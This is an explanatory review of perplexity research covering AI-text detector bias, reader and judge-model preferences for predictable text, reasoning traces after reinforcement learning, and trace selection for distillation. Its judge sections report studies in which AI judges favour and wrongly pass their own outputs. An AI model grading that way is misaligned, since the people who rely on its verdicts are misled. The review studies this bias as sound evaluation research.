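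Bias can also have causes other than perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a commercial detector, on the essays Liang used. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, but its scores barely correlated with log-perplexity. It showed no significant bias on Czech essays.

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 detectors on student essays for bias by gender, race or ethnicity, economic status and whether the writer was still learning English. Their employer, Pindrop, reports that only 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and trait showed a significant effect of meaningful size, and that these effects went in different directions. The clearest pattern was that most detectors flagged English learners more often.

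Liang's finding about perplexity in English therefore holds with a newer scoring model. But neither his group's 61% nor Binoculars' 99.67% is a general error rate for detectors, because the rate changes with the detector, the threshold and the essays.

### Formulaic prose and predictable genres

Fluent native writers can also produce highly predictable text if they rely on set phrases. In *Perplexity Games*, Kurzynski compared Mao Zedong's works with the fiction of Eileen Chang and Mo Yan and with 102 contemporary Chinese novels. Three Chinese GPT models scored 10,000 passages of 100 characters from each collection. Mao's prose had by far the lowest perplexity under all three models, and Chang's had the highest.

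Mao's political writing repeats phrases such as "the whole nation" and pairs words such as "proletariat" and "bourgeoisie", so one makes the other easy to predict. Chang combines simple verbs, which many different words could follow, with rare descriptions such as "teak-frame bedsteads with stretched woven rattan".

The models may also have seen a lot of political language in training, since their data included news and Wikipedia. That would lower the KL term even if Mao's prose were no more repetitive than fiction. Two further experiments suggest that repetition also matters. Kurzynski counted characters, words and longer sequences in equal-sized samples, without using a language model, and Mao's writing consistently had the lowest entropy. Kurzynski also trained small models from scratch on equal amounts of text from each collection, so they had no earlier exposure to political language.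 The models trained on Mao reached low perplexity on their own training text most easily.

Kurzynski likens this style to machine text from methods that always seek the most probable continuation, such as beam search. The comparison is suggestive, but Kurzynski scored no machine text and ran no detector. The study also compares political prose with fiction, so some of the difference may come from genre rather than Maoist style. Other political speeches and essays would have been a better baseline.

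Genre alone can make human text score in the same range as machine text. In Al Ali's Czech data, human samples from a general collection of news, magazines and books averaged a log-perplexity of 3.30, and GPT-4o's imitations of them averaged 2.14. A cut-off halfway between these averages would be 2.72, but human-written Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40, and thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, averaged 2.34. If the abstracts' scores follow a bell curve with the reported spread, this cut-off would wrongly flag about 85% of them as machine-written.

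Detectors that don't use perplexity can have the same problem. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple word-frequency classifier on the general collection. It was about 99% accurate there but flagged 80.2% of the same abstracts as machine-written.

Kirichenko (2026) argues in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* that technical specifications, editorial rules and website templates limit a writer's choices in a similar way. These constraints can also make detectors look better than they are. If the human texts in a test come from some websites and the machine texts from others, a detector can learn to recognise the source. In Kirichenko's collection of 1,882 Russian documents, a classifier given only each document's source typically separated human from machine text perfectly.

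### Machine text that scores as human

Machine text passes as human when its words are about as surprising as the scoring models predict, or more so. Some source models produce such text more often than others. In March 2024, for example, Binoculars detected 42% of GPT-4's responses but 97% of Gemini's.

Sampling settings can also make machine text look human, since text sampled from a base model without truncation can be more surprising than human prose. Binoculars compares a text with base Falcon's predictions, so plain samples from base Falcon should score about 1, as human prose does, which is above the threshold below which Binoculars labels text machine-written. Kirichenko cites RAID, a benchmark of machine text from 11 models, as evidence that detectors' performance drops sharply when the sampling method changes.

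The task also affects how machine-written a text looks, even when the model stays the same. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays and then revise their style. The revision raised the essays' perplexity, and the seven detectors' detection rates fell from as high as 100% to at most 13%. In CoAT, a large Russian collection that Kirichenko describes, detection accuracy was 0.99 for freely generated text and 0.621 for machine translations. A translation follows a person's choice of what to say, which may explain some of the difference, but the collection also used different models for different tasks.

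Kirichenko gave each model the same task with different instructions, using 45 tasks and models from four families, and scored how machine-like each text was on four measures. Changing the instructions moved three of the measures in one direction and the fourth, a language model acting as judge, in the other. Reformatting one text without altering its words changed a confident verdict of machine-written to human-written.

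Binoculars misses much of the machine text in languages its scoring models predict poorly, but it seldom labels human text as machine-written. Hans and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT's writing in Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic, and recall, the share of machine text it caught, was low in all four. A scorer with poor predictions adds a large KL term to human and machine text alike, so both look surprising and tend to be classified as human.

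Better scoring models should help, as Hans and colleagues suggested. In *VietBinoculars*, Nguyen and Akilesh (2025) replaced the Falcon models with a pair built for Vietnamese, PhoGPT-4B and its chat version, and chose new thresholds. Accuracy exceeded 99% on Vietnamese news and literary texts, better than the original Binoculars. Because they changed the models and thresholds together, the gain can't be credited to the models alone.

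Short, informal posts are difficult to classify even in a scorer's strongest language. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) collected 3,000 social-media posts about nine disasters. They made a lightly proofread version of each, then used Qwen2.5-7B to write a new post from the same facts and a more emotional version of that new post. They tested Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and language-model judges in 14 configurations without training them on disaster posts. AUC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, about the same as guessing. The best configuration caught only 3.6% of the machine posts at thresholds meant to keep false accusations low.

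Training on other disasters raised another detector's AUC to 0.817. But a classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, punctuation and hashtags, reached an AUC of 0.784 when distinguishing the original posts from the factual machine versions. When Zhou and Zhan evened out these surface differences, the trained detector's AUC on that comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594. The detector also gave different scores to two machine-written versions of a post when one was more emotional.

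### How much a verdict proves

A low perplexity score is good evidence of machine writing only if the detector seldom flags human text of the same kind. Many detectors miss a large share of machine writing, so a high score is usually weaker evidence that a person wrote the text.

Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays and models wrote 100 of them. Binoculars caught 42% of GPT-4's responses and wrongly flagged 0.33% of the learners' essays. At those rates, it would flag 42 of the machine essays and about 3 of the human ones, so about 93% of its flags would be correct. But 58 of the 955 essays it passed would also be machine-written, so a passed essay would still have a 6% chance of being machine-written, only a little below the 10% chance before the test.

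A flag is much weaker evidence of machine writing at the average false-positive rate that Liang and colleagues found on TOEFL essays. If 100 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, a detector that caught all 100 would also flag about 551 of the 900 human essays, so only 15% of the flagged students would have used a model.

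## Whether readers and judge models prefer predictable text

Researchers have used perplexity to grade writing as well as to guess who wrote it. They reason that a model trained on human text should give high probability to text that resembles human writing, and that readers should prefer such text. Human ratings support this only up to a point, and the best-known ratings are of text from GPT-2 and other models of its generation.

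### Ratings across the likelihood range

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 paid raters judge 100 GPT-2 passages chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities. Each passage was a 30-token continuation of the first 20 words of an article, and the raters used a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

Average ratings rose with a passage's log-probability up to −58.09, then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the likelihood trap. Over 30 tokens, −58.09 is 1.94 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 7. One continuation of an article about the Atlanta Falcons repeated the article's opening words and had a log-probability of −14 (a perplexity of about 1.6). A sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74 (about 12), and a string of garbled names had one of −229 (about 2,000).

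Fewer than 0.5% of plain samples from GPT-2 were probable enough to fall into the trap, so it mainly affects methods that search for likely text, such as beam search. Zhang and colleagues compared 20 combinations of ordinary sampling method and setting, using nearly 10,000 passages and over 38,000 paired ratings. The more predictable settings got better ratings, and plain sampling, which produced the most varied text, got the worst.

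However, probability did not fully explain the ratings. The researchers paired passages sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with plain samples of the same total probability, and raters clearly preferred the low-temperature passages. The difference was less clear for the other samplers they paired this way. They also built a sampler that favoured passages with high total probability but discarded any beyond the turning point. It did worse than every other method at the same level of variety. One reason may be that a single cut-off doesn't suit every prompt, since it removed almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others.

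The raters agreed only weakly on which of two passages was better, scoring about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ranking of the sampling methods held up when a second group of raters judged the same passages, so the averages are more reliable than any one person's rating.

### The expected amount of information

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation for the turning point in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They argue that people use language to pass on information efficiently. A text with too little information is dull, and one with too much is hard to process. Text that seems human should therefore carry about as much information as human text does on average. If p(y) is the probability of a whole text y in human language, H(p) is the entropy of whole texts, and ε is some small margin, the proposal is:

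H(p) − ε ≤ −ln p(y) ≤ H(p) + ε

Since nobody knows p, Meister and colleagues used a model's probabilities instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on stories and BART on news summaries, then estimated each model's entropy for each prompt from 100 plain samples. Raters used a 0-to-7 scale to score human texts and the output of several sampling and search methods. They judged the stories on fluency and naturalness, and the summaries on quality and accuracy.

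The human texts and the three best-rated machine texts for each prompt fell within one standard deviation of the model's entropy more often than plain samples did. Texts inside this range had higher average ratings than those outside it. Poorly rated texts tended to carry too little information, even after adjusting for length.

These results are much better evidence against very predictable text than against very surprising text. Most of the methods favoured likely words, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts were on the surprising side of the range.

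Carrying the expected amount of information is also not enough to make a text good. The information content of plain samples from a model clusters around the model's entropy, yet these samples got the worst ratings in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Meister and colleagues' proposal allows for this, because it treats human-likeness as necessary but not sufficient for quality. The result also raises the question of whether to use the model's entropy or that of human language. The model's entropy is a good substitute only if the model is calibrated, and Cao and colleagues found that base models' entropy drifts too high as they generate text.

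Readers may prefer text somewhat more predictable than human prose. Ratings in Zhang and colleagues' experiment peaked at a perplexity of about 7, while Holtzman and colleagues measured 12.38 for human text under GPT-2. The comparison is rough because the passages differed in length and source.

### Quality after preference training

Most models now go through preference training, which changes the relationship between probability and quality. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) examine it in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. They start from the earlier formula for the ideal result of preference training, with its reward r(y) and penalty weight β. Writing p for the old probabilities, q for the new ones and Z for the constant that makes them add up to 1, this becomes:

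ln q(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z

Over a large sample from the trained model, the average of ln q(y) is close to minus the model's entropy, which is a constant. The averages of ln p(y) and r(y)/β must therefore add up to nearly a constant, so if one is higher, the other is lower.

Tan and colleagues varied the sampler because the average probability and average reward of a collection of responses barely change when the sampler is fixed. They generated responses from a preference-trained version of Llama 2 7B, using 25 combinations of sampler and temperature, and calculated the probabilities with the model as it was before that training. More probable individual responses tended to get higher rewards (rank correlation 0.38), but collections with a higher average probability tended to have a lower average reward (correlation −0.93). Higher temperatures produced less probable text with higher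 rewards.

Low perplexity could therefore help researchers pick the better of two responses but lead them to pick the worse of two sampler settings. This would matter to those who compare systems by average perplexity. But Tan and colleagues measured quality with the same reward model used in training, and no person rated the responses. They also used the probability of whole responses instead of an average per token, so differences in length may have influenced both correlations.

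No one appears to have repeated the earlier human experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. Ahmed and Singh (2026) still rely on the studies from 2020 to 2022 to describe the turning point. That point may well have moved, since current models seldom fall into the repetitive loops that made GPT-2's most probable text so bad.

Human preferences may also help make machine text predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites 2025 work that attributes the narrowing of models' output partly to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to favour familiar text. Training on their preferences could then amplify that tendency, as in the earlier example with four openings.

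### Judges and low-perplexity answers

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model to grade answers or choose the better of two. Model judges have known biases. They may favour the answer shown first, the longer one, or one they generated.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) measured how much judge models favor their own answers in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two models. Eight of those models served as judges, and each saw every pair in both orders. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

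Some of that difference could arise without any bias. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs behind these figures. If GPT-4's answers were better most of the time, votes for the other model would more often be close calls or mistakes, and even an unbiased judge would disagree with them more often.

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judge models favour their own answers because those answers are familiar to them. They computed each answer's perplexity under the judge, given the question, and grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Most judges chose the lower-perplexity answer more often, and four of the six they could test showed this preference more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, the judges' choices were about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own, except for two older models, Dolly and StableLM. A follow-up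 with Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also found that they preferred lower-perplexity answers more strongly than people did.

The explanation is plausible, since every judge in the perplexity analysis gave its own answers lower perplexity on average. But the analysis left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. OpenAssistant's Pythia model is a partial counterexample. It strongly favoured low-perplexity answers and gave its own answers low perplexity, yet it rated its own answers slightly too low by the researchers' measure.

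### How much of the bias perplexity explains

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested the perplexity explanation on newer models. Their judges marked one answer at a time as passing or failing specific criteria, such as containing no commas, instead of choosing between two answers. For many of these criteria, a program could determine the correct verdict.

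The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the failed criteria for its own programs and an average of 1.9% for those of unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. Better models make mistakes that are harder to spot, which could also raise the ratio, but GPT-5's ratio stayed well above 1 in most groups of similarly difficult programs.

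To control for familiarity, Pombal and colleagues divided the answers into quarters by their perplexity under the judge, then recomputed the ratio within each quarter. They could do this only for the nine open-weight judges because it required access to the models' probabilities. If low perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be about 1 among answers of similar perplexity. The table shows the ratio for the quarter with the lowest perplexity, and splits the judges' own answers by whether the judge, when asked, correctly identified them as its own. IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions, and HealthBench covers medical conversations.

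| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Judge identified its own answer | Judge did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Among answers in the lowest quarter of perplexity, self-preference clearly remained on LiveCodeBench, was very small on HealthBench, and was absent on IFEval. The other quarters provide little evidence because judges' own answers rarely fell into them. Even within the lowest quarter, a judge's own answers could have had the lowest perplexities, so the comparison only roughly controls for perplexity. The LiveCodeBench result is therefore evidence that perplexity doesn't fully explain self-preference, but it could still play a large role.

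At least on code, whether a judge identified its own work separated biased from unbiased verdicts more sharply. Perplexity could still play a part if a judge identifies its answers by their familiarity, though Ackerman and Panickssery found no consistent relation between perplexity and self-recognition in Llama 3 8B. Answer length also mattered. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio across all 12 judges was 0.90 for their shortest answers and 5.32 for their longest.

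The two studies also gave their judges different tasks. Wataoka and colleagues had judges compare two answers directly. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on IFEval was much stronger with this method than when judges checked one criterion at a time.

Perplexity also doesn't fully explain why judge models prefer English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. They had instructions to ignore the language, but most still favoured English answers.

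Zhou and colleagues tested whether lower perplexity could explain a judge's preference for English answers by comparing the strength of the preference with the difference in log-perplexity between the two answers. For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge model, the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. In a simple linear fit, perplexity would explain about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

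The fit explained more of the variation when it included the answers' language, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The improvement was much smaller for Chinese. These figures may understate the role of perplexity, because the researchers had GPT-4.1 reword each answer in the judge's own style before measuring its perplexity. They acknowledge that this step could add noise, which would weaken the correlation and make language look more important than it is.

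*Is the Judge Its Twin?* points out that earlier studies of these biases examined only finished models. It separates post-training's effect on a model's writing from its effect on the model's judgements. Post-training made the writing more predictable but barely increased the model's preference for predictable text when it acted as a judge. A judge model that favours familiar text may therefore have acquired most of that tendency in pretraining.

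### Why a judge can't confirm a perplexity score

If a judge model favours low-perplexity text, its verdicts will tend to agree with perplexity scores even when readers' opinions don't. Suppose each question has a familiar answer with lower perplexity and an unusual answer with higher perplexity, and readers are evenly split between them. If the judge picks the familiar answer 70% of the time, a researcher who relies on its verdicts will find that lower perplexity predicts the better answer 70% of the time, even though it matches readers' choices only half the time.

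The same problem affects tests of new sampling methods. Ahmed and Singh report that their sampler, EPIC, beat the usual truncation methods on creative writing and summaries, but a model judge made those comparisons. The judge may have picked the texts people would like best, or those most familiar to it. This problem doesn't affect EPIC's better results on mathematics problems, which depend on correct answers.

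Using a judge from another company helps only partly, since post-trained models assign high probability to one another's text. A panel of judges is better, but its members can share errors. When Pombal and colleagues had five judges from different model families vote on LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18. On tests that every model's program had failed, the judges agreed with one another more than chance would predict. Since the correct verdict on these tests was always "fail", the judges must have wrongly passed some of the same programs. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge's vote less weight when the judge assigns an answer high probability, but they did not test this.

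Human ratings are therefore still necessary, and matched pairs like those of Zhang and colleagues would make them more informative. If two texts have the same perplexity under a judge model, perplexity can't explain why readers and the model prefer the same one.

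## What the perplexity of reasoning traces has been used to show

Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it more likely to use good reasoning it could already produce. Some of the evidence comes from measuring the perplexity of a trained model's traces under the base model it started from. The argument is that if the perplexity is low, the base model could have produced those traces itself.

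### Scoring a trained model's traces with its base model

The best-known version of this argument is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They took two problems from AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition. For each problem, they collected 16 responses from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, 16 from a version trained with reinforcement learning and, for comparison, eight from OpenAI's o1. They then measured the perplexity of each response under the base model, given the problem. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, and Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

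Two problems are a very small sample, and most of the support for this conclusion comes from a different measurement, pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, the researchers also read the base model's successful traces for the hardest problems. They found at least one valid trace for most of those problems.

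Researchers used the perplexity result to argue that the base model could already produce the traces themselves, not only the answers. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, so it could in principle produce any trace. The claim is informative only if the base model would produce such reasoning in a realistic number of attempts, and low perplexity is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

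### How an average can hide the decisive steps

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a trace, and most of them do little to solve the problem. When a trained model restates the question or repeats its earlier results, those tokens are almost entirely predictable and lower the average. The trace could therefore have low perplexity even if it contains a few steps that the base model would rarely take.

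Suppose a trained model writes a trace of 1,000 tokens. Under the base model, 980 of them carry 0.2 nats of surprise each. The other 20 each have a probability of 5%, or 3.0 nats of surprise. The average is 0.26 nats, which gives a perplexity of 1.29. If the base model's own traces average 0.47 nats, a perplexity of 1.60, the trained model's trace looks more typical of the base model than the base model's own writing. Yet the base model would choose the same 20 tokens only about once in 10²⁶ attempts. If the trained model also copies 500 tokens at 0.01 nats each, the perplexity drops to 1.19, but the 20 choices remain just as unlikely.

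Using the total probability of the trace instead wouldn't solve the problem, because every long text is improbable, including the ones a model writes. The useful quantity, which perplexity doesn't measure, is the chance that the base model produces any trace with the same essential steps, however it words them.

Real traces have a few important positions among many routine ones. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of base and trained models at every position of the trained models' traces. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that can't exceed 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for a model trained with SimpleRL, the recipe also used for the trained model in Yue's perplexity test. It was close to zero at over 83% of positions for a model trained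 with DAPO, a less restrictive method.

The team then swapped tokens between the models during generation. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's raised accuracy towards the trained model's level. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the base model's lowered accuracy to the base model's level. A few token choices therefore account for most of the benefit of training, and they barely affect an average over the whole trace.

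This study also partly supports Yue's conclusion. At the positions where the models differed most, training mainly moved probability among tokens that were already leading candidates in the base model, and seldom introduced new ones. So the base model could usually have produced any single decisive token, but that doesn't mean it would produce enough of them in one trace, as the example with 20 choices shows.

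Two studies use entropy to identify the important positions in a reasoning trace. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes about 20% of tokens as "forks", where the model is uncertain and its choice sets the direction of the reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed the entropy at these forks but barely changed it elsewhere. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds higher entropy at words that connect steps, such as "first", "because" and "however", and when a model checks or corrects its work.

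### Perplexity over the course of training

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity throughout training rather than only at the start and end. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems and computed perplexity on a subset of MATH500, a standard test set.

As training went on, the trained model's responses became more predictable to the base model, which agrees with Yue's result. But the base model's responses, including the correct ones, became less predictable to the trained model. If the two models were simply growing more alike, both kinds of text should have become easier to predict.

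The cross-entropy identity explains the second trend. The base model doesn't change, so neither does the entropy of its responses. When their log-perplexity under the trained model rises, the KL divergence from the base model to the trained model must have risen by the same amount. (Nguyen and colleagues averaged perplexities rather than log-perplexities, which gives extra weight to the most surprising responses, but they also found that the average log-probability of the base model's correct solutions fell.)

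The first trend is harder to interpret because the writer is now the trained model, so both its entropy and its divergence from the base model can change. The table gives invented figures for both, in nats per token. Before training, the divergence is small but not zero because the sampler uses a lowered temperature.

| Writer | Entropy | KL divergence to the base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
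|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.00 |
| Trained model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.46 |

The traces' perplexity falls from 3.00 to 2.46 even though their divergence from the base model has grown sixfold. The trained model has become so much more consistent in its choices that the fall in entropy outweighs the added divergence.

Yue's group reports entropies for the same two models, which give a rough idea of how much room there was for this. At a temperature of 0.6 on AMC23, another set of competition problems, the entropy was 0.47 for the base model and 0.22 for the trained model. If these figures are in nats and also hold for the two AIME problems, the divergence could have risen by 0.25 nats per token, or 250 nats over 1,000 tokens, before the trained model's traces had higher perplexity than the base model's.

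The identity allows a sixfold increase, but nobody has shown that it happened in these models, and the actual rise was probably much smaller. The Qwen team's results suggest that a SimpleRL model differs from its base model at very few positions, so the average divergence is likely to be low. For this pair, the more likely problem is that a few unusual choices don't show up in the average.

Nguyen's third result is that training improved accuracy on problems where the base model already gave its correct solutions a fairly high probability, and lowered accuracy where that probability was low. The training method can explain this, because the model learns only from its own attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Updates from easier problems can also lower the probability of the rare correct solutions to harder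 ones.

One model in the study started with two ways of solving problems, writing code and reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and it almost entirely replaced code during training. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions on which code had worked better. In this case, predictable traces were a sign that the model had dropped a method it still needed.

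### How entropy changes during reinforcement learning

Other studies support the claim that entropy usually falls. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop early in training in every run without measures to prevent it. According to a summary of the paper, the experiments covered 11 models from four families and removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

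The paper fits the relation between a model's entropy H and its performance R with a simple formula, in which a and b are constants for a given training setup:

R = b − a × exp(H)

Here exp(H) is essentially the branching factor, so performance in these runs rose linearly as the branching factor fell. It could not exceed b − a, its value when the model has only one option left.

Entropy falls because the tokens that earn reward are mostly ones to which the model already assigns high probability. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives a similar explanation. It sorts tokens by their effect on entropy and finds that those that lower it consistently outweigh those that raise it.

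*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three parts of the training setup that influence the fall in entropy: the variety of the training data, the number of updates a model makes from the same batch of attempts, and the clipping threshold, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. DAPO raises the upper limit so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability, and in the Qwen team's comparison this made entropy rise steadily. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, an "entropy explosion" in which the model's choices become too random for it to learn from them. A low perplexity score for a DAPO model's traces therefore needs an explanation other than entropy collapse.

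Lower entropy can't account for all the narrowing that Yue's group observed, either. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the base model.

A small informal experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3 models tested a guess about why some heavily trained models write in an odd, clipped style. If training rewards short reasoning, a model might learn to pack more information into each token, which should raise entropy. The experiment computed entropy from how often each token appeared in finished traces. The traces of a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning had about 0.7 bits less entropy than those of an instruction-tuned version told to think before answering. In a larger Qwen3 model, traces also had lower entropy than ordinary answers or a base model's continuations.

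These frequencies ignore context, so, as in Srivastava's low-temperature experiment, they are weak evidence of how predictable each next word is. The comparison also used finished models, one of them from an older Qwen generation, rather than checkpoints from a single training run. Entropy could have fallen at first, as the model dropped decorative language, then risen as it compressed what was left.

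### Comparing methods of solution directly

A more direct way to find out whether training adds new reasoning is to compare the methods that the traces use. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* for Qwen3-14B and a version they had trained on mathematics. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A language model described the method behind each response, then sorted the descriptions into "routes" without being shown which model had written each response. Two responses shared a route if they differed only in notation, arithmetic or wording. A second language model checked the labels.

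The trained model used an average of 2.66 routes per question, compared with the base model's 3.24. But 487 of its 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, took a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming task, which involved finding patterns that occur near each other in a text, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a faster binary search.

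The base model may be capable of a route that doesn't appear in its 16 responses. If it takes a route once in 20 attempts on average, there is a 44% chance that 16 attempts will all miss it. A second batch of 16 base responses would also contain some routes missing from the first, so part of the 12.7% reflects the small sample. In the binary-search example, training clearly turned an uncommon method into the usual one, but even there the base model's true rate could be as high as 17% without making the result very surprising.

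Cheng and colleagues also drew 1,024 responses per problem, so the lack of a correct response is stronger evidence that a model can rarely, if ever, produce one. In BoxNet, a planning task in which a model moves coloured boxes to their targets, Google's Gemma 3 12B failed to solve one problem in all 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics, it solved the same problem 749 times. The base model's success rate on that problem was very probably below 0.3%, so the ability was new for practical purposes, even if the base model assigned a tiny probability to a correct plan.

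Training broadened coverage on some tests and narrowed it on others. For Qwen, the share of BoxNet problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The share fell from 90% to 83% on AIME 2024 and rose from 77% to 83% on AIME 2025, though each AIME change came from only two problems. Yue's finding that base models solve more problems than trained ones given enough attempts therefore often holds, particularly in mathematics, but not always.

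Cheng's group didn't measure perplexity and used different models from Yue's, but their results fit the identity well. A model that settles on fewer routes has lower entropy, and one that takes routes its base model rarely uses has a higher divergence from it.

### "Naturalness" when one model learns from another

Perplexity has a more practical use in distillation, in which a smaller student model trains on reasoning traces written by a stronger teacher. When several teachers solve the same problem correctly, an earlier method, GRAPE, picks the trace to which the student assigns the lowest perplexity. Researchers call such a trace "natural" to the student, meaning that it fits that model well, and the calculation doesn't use any human writing.

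Just, Ko and Jia (2025) found in *The Signal is in the Steps* that selecting the traces most probable under the student model works when all the traces come from one teacher. They divided traces from QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, into thirds by their probability under a student and trained the student separately on each third. Accuracy on mathematics tests averaged 38.2% with the most probable third and 32.0% with the least probable.

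The measure failed when the researchers compared teachers. Traces from Qwen3-32B had the highest average probability under two students but produced the worst results after training. QwQ-32B's traces produced the best results without being the most probable. The researchers blame repetition and filler, which also weaken the test in Yue's study. In one trace, the model reached the answer 177 three times. The student gave the last digit a probability of 16% the first time, 90.4% the second and 99.99% the third. The digit's perplexity is 6.2 at the first occurrence but 1.9 when averaged over all three. This drop doesn't reflect greater confidence in the calculation, because the student could copy the later digits from earlier in the text.

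A false statement becomes predictable in the same way. In "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", the first "3" had a probability of 4.9% and the second had 97.7%. By the end of a long trace, scoring with the full context instead of only nearby text raised the log-probability by 0.8 to 1.1 nats per token. The effect was largest for Qwen3-32B, the most repetitive of the three teachers.

Just and colleagues therefore proposed a local score. They split each trace into reasoning steps, compute the average log-probability of each step given only the question and a few preceding steps, then average over the steps. Every step counts equally regardless of length, and the student can't raise the score by copying from much earlier steps. The next table gives the average accuracy of two students on seven mathematics tests after training on 817 traces, one per problem, from a pool written by three teachers.

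| Selection rule | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.3% | 44.5% |
| Random trace | 40.7% | 65.1% |
| Most probable as a whole | 41.2% | 63.2% |
| Highest local score | 44.0% | 72.6% |

For the larger student, choosing the most probable trace was slightly worse than choosing at random. The local score did much better, but a trace can still score well if an early step is wrong and the later steps follow correctly from it.

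In a larger comparison, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five base models on traces from each of 11 teachers. They found that relying on the local score can also lead to bad choices. The table shows results for five of those teachers with Qwen2.5-7B as the student. Both surprise columns are in nats per token, and accuracy is the student's average on four mathematics tests after training.

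| Teacher | Student's accuracy | Average surprise | Average local surprise | Rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 0.65 | 1.16 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 50.0% | 0.77 | 1.27 | 2.95 |
| Nemotron-Super | 48.3% | 0.60 | 1.04 | 3.08 |
| Magistral-Small | 47.6% | 0.55 | 1.03 | 3.09 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.7% | 1.36 | 1.78 | 3.83 |

Magistral-Small's traces were the least surprising to the student by either measure, yet three of the other four teachers produced a better student. The most surprising traces, from GPT-OSS-20B, produced the worst student. Yang and colleagues argue that very familiar traces leave a student little to learn, while very unfamiliar ones are too far from anything it can do. A teacher's own test score was also a poor predictor of how well the student did. Qwen3-8B scored 82.5% on the same tests and DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1%, but this student learned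 more from Qwen3-8B, the smaller model.

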